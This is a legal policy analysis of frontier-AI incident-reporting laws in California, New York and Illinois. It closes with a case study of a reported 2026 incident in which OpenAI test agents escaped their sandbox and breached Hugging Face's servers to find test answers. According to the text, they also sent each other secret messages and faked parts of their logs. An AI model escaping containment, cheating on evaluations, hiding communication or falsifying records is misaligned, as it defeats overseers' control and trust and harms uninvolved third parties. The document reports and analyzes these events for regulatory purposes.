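A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The law does not define discovery. Discovery probably requires more than a suspicion, and the developer has to know every fact that makes the event a critical safety incident. A developer that learns in March that its model weights were stolen, and in June that the theft led to an injury, discovers the incident in June.

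If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This could be the police, a public health department or another agency with jurisdiction, depending on the danger. According to the committee's September analysis, the developer must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days.

Cal OES must provide a way of reporting that covers four items:

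- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

The last item matters because companies often use their newest models internally before release, when outsiders are unlikely to see a failure. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries may tell the state about a danger that has not yet led to an incident, but they report the developer's assessments and are not alerts.

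A developer that learns more after reporting may file an amended report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

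The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity may be hard to achieve because only a few companies train models of this size, and a reader could probably guess which one was involved in a serious incident.

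Federal rules may eventually replace much of this procedure. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and violating that standard becomes a violation of California law. This spares companies from reporting the same incident twice, but the federal rule does not have to require a report to California, so the state might have to ask the federal government for information about an incident.

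### The penalty and whom it reaches

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

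Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not apply to them. A startup that trained a frontier model and concealed a fatal incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53. It might face a small penalty under the Unfair Competition Law or a lawsuit from the victim's family.

The July amendments set a maximum fine of $10 million for a repeated and knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. Less serious violations had much lower limits, down to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, with 30 days to correct the first one. The final law is more lenient than the July text toward the worst violations but allows a much larger fine for an innocent mistake.

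### Stolen weights under SB 1047 and SB 53

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Autonomous behavior, loss of weights, failed controls or unauthorized use that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm | One of four listed kinds of critical safety incident |
| Harm required | None | Death or injury for incidents involving weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; none for deception of the developer |
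| Trigger | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Discovering the incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, plus a 24-hour alert if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour alert |
| Contents | Not specified | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, link to internal use |
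| Confidentiality | No specific exemption from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Penalty | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The effect of the harm requirement is clearest in the earlier example, where an intruder copies a dangerous model's weights. SB 1047 would most likely have required the developer to tell the state by Thursday afternoon, 72 hours after an engineer worked out what had happened. Under SB 53, the developer has to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

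SB 53 makes the reporting decision simpler for developers. It is usually easier to show that someone was injured than that a theft made a catastrophe more likely, and a company no longer has to guess what an unknown thief might do. Cal OES will also receive fewer reports about events that turn out not to matter, which fits the working group's advice to start with narrow criteria.

The loss is serious, though, because a report that arrives after an injury comes too late to prevent it. The developer may also not learn for years, if ever, that a theft has become reportable, because it cannot monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's machines and an attacker has no reason to reveal which model they used.

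The 24-hour rule does not fill the gap, since it applies only to critical safety incidents. The committee's example of an urgent case was a developer detecting that its model had helped make a bioweapon. If nobody had yet released the weapon or been hurt by it, that event would not clearly fit any of the four definitions, so SB 53 would probably not require the developer to alert the authorities.

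This fits poorly with the purpose the legislature gave in its findings, that incident reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help the state respond when models develop dangerous new abilities. Stolen weights are an emerging risk, and the item dropped after July would have made new abilities directly reportable. The working group had also wanted agencies to revise the criteria based on experience. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident.

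The state could still learn about the theft in other ways. The developer might report it voluntarily, although the public records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents and might not protect a report of this theft. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, so if it promised there to report thefts to the state, it could be fined for failing to do so.

An employee might also come forward, and SB 53 protects those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The theft of a sufficiently dangerous model could meet that test even if no one is injured. The whistleblower chapter defines critical safety incidents more widely, to include thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. This definition helps determine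 which employees are protected, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

Now suppose that a month after the theft the intruder uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. The theft has become a critical safety incident, and the developer has 15 days from discovering this to report it. Cal OES might not receive the report until more than six weeks after the theft, whereas SB 1047 would have required one within three days of the engineer's discovery. The longer period gives investigators time to establish what happened, which should make the report more accurate. But the developer can file a short report and amend it later, so there seems to be little reason for the state to wait that long for a first notice.

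If the attack is still going on and threatens other patients, SB 53 requires an alert within 24 hours, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. The alert also goes to someone who can respond, such as the police.

The change of recipient has a similar advantage for the full report. Cal OES already houses the state's cybersecurity center and is used to coordinating responses. Companies may also be a little more candid with Cal OES because it is not the office that would sue them. But that protection is limited, because Cal OES can share reports with other state agencies and the law does not stop the Attorney General from using them as evidence. SB 53 does not include the safe harbors that the working group suggested.

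The list of required contents is also an improvement. Developers must explain why an incident qualifies, which should make it harder to send a one-line email and will show Cal OES how each company interprets the definition. But the list would not require the developer of the stolen model to describe what the model can do, how the intruder got in or whether the weakness has been fixed.

Confidentiality makes it safer for a developer to include such details, since a published account of the break-in could help other thieves. It also means that other companies with the same weakness may not hear about it in time. The working group had suggested letting agencies share anonymized findings with other developers, but SB 53 does not list companies among the recipients to whom Cal OES may send reports. The annual summary could appear many months after the theft.

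Under SB 53, the state can penalize a developer for missing the deadline without proving that the late report caused harm or a threat. SB 1047 would have required that proof. But SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million, a tenth or less of SB 1047's limit for a first violation involving a newly trained model.

### What SB 53 took from SB 1047

There is good evidence that SB 53 as a whole descends from SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode Justice and Economic Security California sponsored both. According to the CalMatters transcript of the September hearing, Wiener described SB 53 as the product of the veto and the working group that followed. He also noted that the threshold of 10^26 operations was consistent with the earlier bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047", the EU's AI Act and the working group's report,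 although it was discussing which models the bill should cover.

The evidence points mainly to the working group as the source of SB 53's reporting duty. The committee presented the duty as a way to carry out the group's recommendation, and so did the sponsors, whose letter appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Neither mentioned the reporting clause in SB 1047. The working group's chapter on adverse events does not mention SB 1047 either, and takes its examples from medicine, transportation and cybersecurity.

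Some of the wording is still similar. Both texts list unauthorized access to model weights and address models that escape human control. SB 53 refers to behavior that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which resembles SB 1047's "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Wiener's office may well have reused parts of the old definition, but the resemblance does not prove it, since anyone drafting a list of serious AI failures in 2025 would probably have included theft of weights and loss of control.

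SB 1047 may also have influenced SB 53 through New York's RAISE Act. An early version of RAISE took its list of incidents from SB 1047, and the Assembly committee's comparison of SB 53 with RAISE led to SB 53's 24-hour rule. California kept its general deadline of 15 days rather than adopting New York's 72 hours, and the committee's analyses do not explain why.

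## The New York and Illinois reporting laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, less than a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and took much of the act's reporting clause from the vetoed bill. The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, keeps SB 1047's 72-hour deadline but applies it to the narrower set of events in SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 also applies the 72-hour deadline to SB 53's set of events.

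### What New York copied from SB 1047 in 2025

*§ 1420. Definitions*, on the legal database Counsel Stack, gives the original definition of a "safety incident" from the act as Hochul first signed it. Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* contains the duty to report.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk test | "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
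| Harm that has already happened | No separate item | "a known incidence of critical harm" |
| Autonomous behavior | Other than at a user's request | Same |
| Model weights | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape | Same six terms, in the same order |
| Controls | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Same, with "any" added |
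| Unauthorized use | Only to cause or materially enable a critical harm | Any unauthorized use |
| Copies | Derivatives only if the developer controls them | No mention of derivatives |
| Start of the 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Same |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
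| Contents | Not specified | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" |

The drafters clearly worked from SB 1047, since they used the same six words about model weights in the same order and an almost identical reasonable belief trigger.

Some of the changes made the New York duty wider. New York counted any unauthorized use, not only use aimed at a critical harm. If a student with no harmful plan had gotten real weapons instructions out of a model, the developer might have had to report it, because the student's success would have been evidence that the model could help someone more dangerous. New York also left out the words "controlled by the developer", so a developer could not have relied on them to avoid reporting a stranger's misuse of a downloaded copy of an open model. The developer could still have argued that the incident did not affect its own model.

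New York's definition of critical harm was narrower than California's. It required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The definition omitted SB 1047's catch-all for comparably grave harms and its separate category for cyberattacks on infrastructure. A blackout caused by criminals who directed a model step by step could have been a critical harm in California, but probably not in New York.

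Another condition in the New York bill would have complicated reports of theft. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer that had protected its weights as well as anyone could might therefore have argued that nothing a thief did with them would be a "critical harm", and that the theft was no evidence of an increased risk of one. SB 1047 had no such exception for careful developers. In an earlier print of the New York bill, the only test was whether the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely, according to the New York State Senate, so the legislature introduced this difficulty late.

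The same revision added the "known incidence" item and made the Attorney General a second recipient. The earlier print already listed what a report must contain, which SB 1047 did not. SB 53 has the same three items in nearly the same words, and Wiener added its reporting duty only in July 2025, after New York's bill had passed, so California most likely borrowed the list from New York.

### The agreement at signing

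Governor Hochul wanted a law closer to California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with SB 53's. Hochul and Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, agreed on a compromise that used much of the California text and kept several provisions of the original bill.

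They did this through a chapter amendment, a common device in New York in which the governor signs the bill the legislature passed and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. The second bill, S8828, reached the Senate on January 8, 2026 and became law on March 27, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026).

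The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which Counsel Stack's copy gives as March 19, 2026. The amendment postponed the start to January 1, 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original had taken effect. A reporting duty modeled on SB 1047 therefore seems to have been in force in New York for eight days. Probably no one took much notice of it, since the governor and the legislature had agreed in December to replace it.

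The replacement text, in the Assembly's version of the amendment (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), repeals the 2025 definitions and adopts SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Failed controls and unauthorized use are no longer reportable in themselves, and autonomous behavior without harm is reportable only if the model deceives its developer in the way SB 53 describes.

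The final law is broader than the 2025 bill in a few respects. A catastrophe now means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100, though the damage threshold is still about $1 billion. The reporting duty also covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the 2025 bill covered only those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train such models. But a developer whose model weights are stolen is much less likely to have to report it.

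### When New York's 72 hours begin

Summaries of the final law give three different starting points for the 72-hour period. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), refers to 72 hours from "the determination" that an incident has occurred. CIO Dive, relying on the governor's announcement, reported that the period starts when a developer learns of the incident. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the duty applies whenever developers "reasonably believe" that an incident has occurred.

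The statute, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), requires a developer to report within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The memo and the sponsor's announcement each describe only one of these triggers. CIO Dive's summary uses "learning", the first trigger in the 2025 bill, which the amendment replaced with "determination".

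Like SB 1047, the text does not specify which trigger governs when the two occur at different times. If a developer could wait for a determination, the reasonable belief trigger would hardly ever matter, but if the earlier trigger governs, the determination trigger adds little.

The statute is still better read as starting the deadline at the earlier trigger. Hochul's memo mentioned only a determination, but the legislature kept the reasonable belief trigger in the statute, and it would have had little reason to keep a trigger that developers could ignore. The act's findings also call for timely reports so that authorities are "promptly informed" of emerging risks. If the deadline ran only from a determination, a slow investigation could delay those reports.

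The word "determination" may have come from the Department of Financial Services, which houses the office that will receive the reports and already counts the reporting deadline in its 2017 cybersecurity regulation from a determination. If so, lawyers used to that regulation may assume the new law works the same way and overlook the second trigger.

Both triggers concern a critical safety incident, so strong evidence that weights were stolen satisfies neither unless the developer also has reason to believe that someone has been hurt. New York's trigger is earlier than California's "discovering", but it leads to earlier reporting only after the harm has happened.

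The 24-hour alert for imminent danger is the same as in California.

### The new office

Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers, defined by the same revenue threshold as in SB 53, pay for the office in proportionate shares. They must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact people, and renew it every two years. This gives the office someone to contact after an incident, which SB 1047 did not provide for.

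DIGIT must set up a reporting system that collects the same four pieces of information as California's, including whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and the first annual summary of anonymized incidents is due in 2028.

New York allows wider sharing of reports within government than California does. Cal OES must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before it shares a report, but New York's DIGIT only "may consider" them. DIGIT must also consider sending reports to the Attorney General, who enforces the law. A company therefore has little assurance that it can discuss a failure with technical staff before facing a prosecutor.

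The recipients are "other governmental entities", a phrase not limited to New York agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for states to share confidential reports. This would help states without their own reporting law, which would otherwise depend on news coverage or a developer's goodwill.

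New York also avoided a gap in SB 53's federal option. A developer that follows a designated federal reporting rule must send New York a copy of each report at the same time it reports to the federal authorities.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The earlier print of the bill allowed $10 million and $30 million, the same as SB 1047's percentage-based maximums for a model that cost $100 million to train. Unlike SB 1047, New York's law does not require proof that the failure to report caused harm or a threat.

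### The power to make rules

DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the act, and section 1429 allows it to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include information gathered after a critical safety incident. The most obvious use of this power would be to require follow-up reports, since the statute leaves amendments optional and a report written within 72 hours will often be incomplete.

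It is less clear whether the office could require reports of near misses, such as a theft of weights that has not injured anyone. The list of examples is open-ended, and such reports would promote safety. A developer would answer that the legislature repealed a definition that covered near misses and chose a narrower one, so an agency should not restore the old one by regulation. That objection is strong against a rule that redefined a critical safety incident, but weaker against a separate duty, such as including thefts in a quarterly summary. Even this limited power is more than California gave any agency, and it is closer to the working group's suggestion that agencies be able to widen the criteria as they learn from reports.

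The state's first steps have mostly been preparatory. In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire and suggested that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Section 1429 would be a doubtful basis for requiring a kill switch, because a kill switch is neither a report nor a publication and the act does not otherwise call for one.

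The registration portal opened on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act a week later. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, the day the reporting duty begins.

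### Illinois

Illinois's legislature sent SB 315 to Governor Pritzker on June 26, 2026, and he signed it ten days later. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), although its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. The firm describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, because the companies they cover operate everywhere.

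Illinois, California and New York define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as the other two states' laws.

Illinois's deadline is clearer than New York's. A developer has 72 hours to report after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law has no alternative trigger based on a determination, so a developer cannot argue that it may wait for its investigators to finish. The 24-hour alert for imminent danger is the same as in the other two states.

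Illinois developers must send each report to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. New York originally planned a similar arrangement, with reports going to an emergency agency and a law office at the same time. This should help in a crisis, because the emergency agency can respond without waiting for the Attorney General, but it also means that a developer always reports directly to the official who can sue it.

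Illinois requires developers to include the date, the reasons and the short statement in their reports. California and New York law instead requires the state to set up a reporting mechanism that includes these items. The practical difference is small once the forms exist, though an Illinois developer would have to supply the information even if the state's form were late.

The law also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold. They face no penalty for not reporting, but the provision partly addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

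Illinois's penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and both states' penalties apply only to large developers. From 2028, those developers must hire an outside auditor each year. The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks but not its section on incident reports, so the auditor would not directly check for missed deadlines. The auditor might still notice one, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have required the auditor to check the reporting duty itself.

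Reports are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The agency's first annual summary is due by January 1, 2029, two years after California's.

### One theft under three laws

Suppose a large developer offers its model in all three states. At 3 p.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer works out that an intruder has copied the weights. Earlier tests showed that the model, without its safeguards, is very good at breaking into computer networks. None of the three laws requires a report, because nobody has been hurt.

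On Monday, April 5, an attacker shuts down an Ohio hospital's computers, and a patient is injured when a drug pump stops. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the hospital's investigators send files from the attacker's server to the developer. The files appear to match the stolen weights, and the logs suggest that the model ran the attack. At 4 p.m. on Friday, the developer's own investigators confirm both points.

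| Law | Start of the period | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Tuesday, April 6, 10 a.m. | Friday, April 9, 10 a.m. | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| New York, if the earlier trigger governs | Tuesday, April 6, 10 a.m. | Friday, April 9, 10 a.m. | DIGIT |
| New York, if the developer may wait for a determination | Friday, April 9, 4 p.m. | Monday, April 12, 4 p.m. | DIGIT |
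| California, if discovery requires confirmation | Friday, April 9 | Saturday, April 24 | Cal OES |

A cautious company would send its first report to all the recipients by 10 a.m. on Friday, before its investigators had finished. It could use the same text for all three states, since they ask for the same information. The "date of the critical safety incident" could mean the date of the theft or of the injury, so it would be sensible to give both. A large developer that did not report could face up to $1 million in penalties in each state for a first violation.

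The patient's location in Ohio makes no difference. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and none of the three definitions depends on where the injury occurs. Ohio authorities would not automatically receive any of these reports.

They might receive the 24-hour alert if the attack were still threatening patients, since the alert goes to whichever authority is appropriate. But under all three laws, the 24 hours start when the developer "discovers" the danger. If discovery requires confirmation, the alert would be due at 4 p.m. on Saturday, 30 hours after the ordinary report is due in Illinois. A court would probably avoid that result by treating Tuesday's evidence as a discovery, which would make the alert due at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. The same reading of "discovering" would make California's ordinary deadline earlier, on April 21.

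Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025, the developer would probably have had to report the theft by 3 p.m. on Thursday, March 4, unless it could show that no reasonable precaution would have prevented or mitigated what the thief might do. New York would then have known about the stolen model a month before the attack on the hospital.

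## Would SB 1047 have required reports of the 2026 AI incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. California's emergency office, Cal OES, concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Wiener said that SB 1047 would have required a report. He was probably right, although OpenAI would have had a serious argument that the breach did not raise the risk of a critical harm.

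### The breach and its discovery

The agents were taking an internal test of their hacking ability. When OpenAI disclosed the breach, it said it had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

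| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message channel, and some forbidden internet access. |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage the day before. It makes repairs and resumes testing. |
| July 9–13 | The agents carry out about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and enter Hugging Face's servers. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified autonomous AI agent attacked it. |
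| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover agents at work in its own systems. It begins stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible. |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026). The number of hacking actions comes from a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August 10 hearing.

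Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware. It had already contacted law enforcement when it announced the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help canceling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. OpenAI realized only then that it was looking at the same attack, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

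### Cal OES and the SB 53 threshold

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told legislators that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow said the state's knowledge of it and of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta came from voluntary disclosure, according to the CalMatters transcript. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and still evaluating the thresholds.

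A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law to Mission Local, saying its purpose was not to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. That describes the statute fairly, but it does not explain which part of the definition this incident failed to meet.

Snow did not explain that either. Bauer-Kahan asked about deaths, injuries and a billion dollars of damage, and the Assembly's background paper described the reporting duty in similar terms. Neither mentioned a model deceiving its developer, the one kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. Nobody had been hurt, so only that kind could have applied.

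In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divided the item into three elements and found each uncertain.

- **Deception of the developer to defeat its controls.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count. But they might also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had hidden what they were doing.
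- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **A manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest element to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model increases what it could do, and an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm is a long way from a catastrophe.

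According to one analysis, OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, though the question was far from clear. The analysis also covered New York and Illinois, which use the same definition but whose reporting duties do not begin until 2027.

The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than breaking out of a sandbox is. Snow's statement came more than two weeks before METR published that finding.

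On the second element, Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better than KQED's, because SB 53's exclusion covers only evaluations meant to draw out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Cal OES could reasonably have decided the remaining element, risk, either way. OpenAI had not taken a position by the time of the hearing, where its representative, John Lindsay, told legislators that he could not give a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation.

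### Whether SB 1047 covered the models

Wiener told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have applied to the breach if Newsom had signed it, because the bill could have applied in several ways. All of them, though, required the incident to affect a covered model or a derivative that OpenAI controlled.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a research model that drove most of the attack. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and only a small number of its staff used it. SB 1047's reporting duty did not depend on release, so this would not have exempted the research model.

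It is harder to establish whether the models were large enough to be covered. OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests a very large training run, but the description doesn't include the number of operations or the cost. Arnold and Llerena call both models frontier models, which SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold but also set a minimum training cost of $100 million. Together, its two figures imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. If computing cost a quarter of that when training began, a model would have needed more than 4 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

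OpenAI trained the research model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. If OpenAI applied this training to an existing covered model, the result would have been either a new covered model or a derivative, depending on how much computing the extra training took. The drafting error that seemed to leave out cheap fine-tunes would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it had combined the model with software tools to make the agents, and the bill separately counted a combination with other software as a derivative.

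SB 1047 would therefore probably have covered at least one of the two models. The main doubt is whether either met the cost test, which OpenAI could have determined from its own records.

### The four routes

The autonomy route fits the breach best because it covered a model's autonomous behavior "other than at the request of a user", and no one at OpenAI asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

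OpenAI could have answered that its researchers had asked for hacking. By its own account, the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and the researchers had removed safeguards so that the models would try harder. The researchers did therefore request hacking, but only of the test's own targets. KQED wrote that the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the building or break into another company's servers. The agents' logs support that distinction. In a passage that OpenAI published, one agent reasoned: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF."

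Some agents acted on messages from other agents, which might look like requests. Counting a second copy of the same model as a "user" would stretch the word a long way, and it would have excluded any group of cooperating agents from the reporting route for behavior that no user requested.

The incident also fits the route on failed controls. The sandbox was a technical control meant to keep the agents off the internet, and its failure let them attack an outside company for days, so it's hard to see how the failure was not critical. The filters did not fail, because OpenAI had switched them off on purpose, although doing so made the company more dependent on the sandbox. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

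An administrative control may also have failed. The people who led the response on July 5 did not grasp the significance of what another team had seen in May. If OpenAI required staff to pass on such observations, someone did not follow that rule. The bill's wording would have fitted less well if OpenAI had no such rule, because there would have been no control to fail.

The other two routes look weak. The agents could attack Hugging Face without the weights leaving OpenAI's machines. However, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19, and the weights route would have applied if that access had let them reach stored weights without permission. As for unauthorized use, nobody was using the models to cause or enable a critical harm. OpenAI's researchers had permission to run the test, and the agents were trying to cheat on it.

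### Whether the risk of a critical harm increased

Wiener argues from the number of routes but leaves out the harder condition, that an event must have "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. Without that increase, even an event that fitted two routes would not have been an AI safety incident.

Hugging Face's losses were far below the $500 million in the bill's definition, and no one was injured. The agents obtained limited private data, and OpenAI said they were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". Such a limited breach does not obviously make mass casualties more likely. OpenAI could also have argued that the breach only revealed what its models could already do. That was not an increase in risk under SB 1047, though it might have been enough to require a report under the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act.

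The case for coverage is that the agents' escape from the sandbox increased the risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, and breaking into a company's servers is such a crime. For several days, agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards operated on the open internet without supervision. They had administrator-level access to parts of a platform that many other organizations depend on for software and data, and an attacker with that access could do damage far beyond the platform itself.

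The increase may have been small and may have ended when Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the agents, but the bill set no minimum, and a temporary increase probably counted. Whether the increase was demonstrable is harder to decide. The Attorney General could have cited OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI would have replied that it was writing about AI agents in general.

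On balance, the argument for coverage is stronger. The agents used their ability against a real company rather than just showing it in a laboratory, and for days no one responsible for them knew. If a court had found no increase in risk there, the autonomy route would have covered very little short of an actual disaster. Still, a developer's lawyer could in good faith have advised against reporting, and SB 1047 left the initial decision on whether to report to the developer.

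SB 1047 did not exempt testing from incident reporting, so the answer would have been the same even though the incident happened in a test. Such an exemption would also be hard to justify when the test harmed a company that had no part in it.

SB 1047 would less clearly have required a report of a lesser escape. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed on July 20 that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The same two routes would have fitted that event, but a post on GitHub would have been much harder to connect with mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

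### When the 72 hours would have ended

Any estimate of the reporting deadlines assumes that SB 1047 was in force as passed, that the breach was an AI safety incident, that the earlier of the bill's two triggers applied, and that OpenAI knew what its responsible staff knew. The deadlines are also approximate because the published accounts give days but not hours.

| Start of the period | What OpenAI had learned | End of the period |
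|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unapproved message channel, and there had been forbidden internet access | June 3 at the latest |
| July 5 | Agent activity had caused an outage, and credentials were exposed | July 8 |
| July 19 | Agents had gained high-level access to OpenAI's own systems | July 22 |
| July 20 | The same agents had broken into Hugging Face | July 23 |

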